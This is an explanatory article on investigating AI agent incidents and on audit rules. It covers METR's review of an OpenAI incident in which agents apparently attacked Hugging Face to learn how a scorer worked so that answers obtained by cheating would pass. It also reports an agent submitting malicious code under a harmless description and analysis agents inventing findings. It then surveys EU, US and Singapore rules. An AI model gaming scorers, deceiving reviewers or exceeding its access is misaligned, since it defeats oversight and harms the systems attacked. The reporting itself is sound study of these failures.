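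They did find mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

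METR noticed no deliberate lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but says it could have missed them. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts. Having people read a larger sample would have avoided that problem but taken more than six days.

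### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The investigators think that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the goal as stealing the test solutions instead of solving the tasks.

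The agents' earlier actions are part of the evidence. Within hours of starting the main message board, they had found a way to produce the required answer for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so a stolen answer alone would not have solved the problem they thought they still had.

The investigators also had the analysis model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. Since most agents had both, these figures don't show which mattered more. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

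The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels also depend on the agents' chains of thought, which can leave out real reasons. The investigators write in their report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer, but in a statement to Fortune, which Forlini quotes, they call this "the main reason". The report's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. I would accept that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer, but I would not rely on the 60% figure.

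### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as such. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

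Critics objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. They also objected that a company that can redact the report and refuse access next time should not be able to call the report independent. Some would prefer investigators with legal powers, like those who examine plane crashes in the United States.

METR wrote in its report that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it credits OpenAI with twice inviting the investigators back and sharing more data when they pointed out gaps.

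The critics seem right about the terms. An auditor who softens a report to be invited back has a conflict of interest, even without a fee, and METR deserves credit for saying so. But the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, and it lets readers judge how complete the evidence was. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not grounds for reassurance about the matters OpenAI placed outside its scope.

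METR had published a proposal for more thorough investigations before this one. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers in a May 2026 report.

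A full investigation would look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower inquiry. The access it asked for was much wider than what it received at OpenAI:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
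|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing events | About 1,300 nearly complete transcripts, most of them on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ideally, tests that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

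The most serious gap is that the investigators couldn't use the model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning a decision with one suspected cause removed. A company that withdraws a dangerous agent should keep a way for investigators to run it in isolation.

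### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, which use one in their work. A bank that builds its own agent for loan decisions would be both. The Act's logging and human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which would include the loan agent but probably not the example shop's refund agent.

| Duty for a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer |
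|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Use the system as the instructions direct |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, for logs under its control | At least six months, for logs under its control |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Give the task to people with the necessary training and authority |
| Documents | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | No equivalent general duty |

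None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

The Act describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but generally doesn't specify what they must record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for loan agents, so a bank could keep logs for years that don't record why its agent refused any applicant.

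The six-month minimum may also be too short. A job applicant who learns eight months later that an agent rejected them unfairly might find that the employer has deleted the log. Other laws can require companies to keep records for longer, and banks have their own rules.

The Act comes closest to requiring a review of individual decisions in its right to an explanation. If a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer honestly, the deployer would have to look at the particular case.

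The GDPR already gives people a related right. They can usually demand human intervention and contest a decision if a company made it solely by automated means and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan could qualify, but a refused refund for a $20 mug almost certainly wouldn't. Both rights depend on somebody complaining, so they would not have exposed the three invented refunds.

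### American rules and Singapore's guidance

American rules on AI safety mostly apply to the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A shop that builds a refund agent on one of these models doesn't take on those duties, but it is still subject to consumer, privacy and payment law when the agent makes the decisions.

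California's new registry of AI auditors comes from a bill, AB 1405. A registry can help a company find an auditor and help the public identify one, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled, and the registry doesn't require the shop to have its agent audited.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that leading technology companies had signed it to police their own AI development. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could in principle examine agents' individual decisions, but committing to appoint one doesn't settle which records the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the results.

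Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, gives much of its advice to organisations that deploy agents. It tells them to limit an agent's tools and permissions before release, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. It also covers what users need to know. In the invented shop, a person might have to approve any refund that brings a customer's daily total above $800. That person would review each of these refunds only before payment, so the shop would still need a later audit to find out whether the approvals were careful or automatic.

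The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement on AI safety, includes auditability as a principle. An auditor can cite it when asking a company to keep better records, but it gives the auditor no legal right to see them.

These rules and standards differ in how close they come to the decisions themselves:

| Rule or standard | Whom it covers | Does it require review of individual decisions? |
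|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Partly, through oversight and explanations on request |
| GDPR | Organisations making significant, fully automated decisions | Yes, when a person exercises the right |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No, it requires published documents and incident reports |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | No enforceable duty |
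| Singapore's agent framework | Organisations using agents, voluntarily | It recommends human approval for some actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | No, it sets requirements for a management system |

None of them requires a company to regularly check a random sample of its agent's decisions against policy. For now, a company that wants these checks has to arrange them through its own rules and contracts. The invented shop's contract with an outside auditor could let the auditor choose the sample, compare the logs with the payment provider's records and report directly to the board. Its contract with the model's supplier should cover access to the exact model version and to any logs that only the supplier holds. The shop should negotiate both contracts before anything goes wrong, because a supplier has much less reason to agree once its model is under suspicion.
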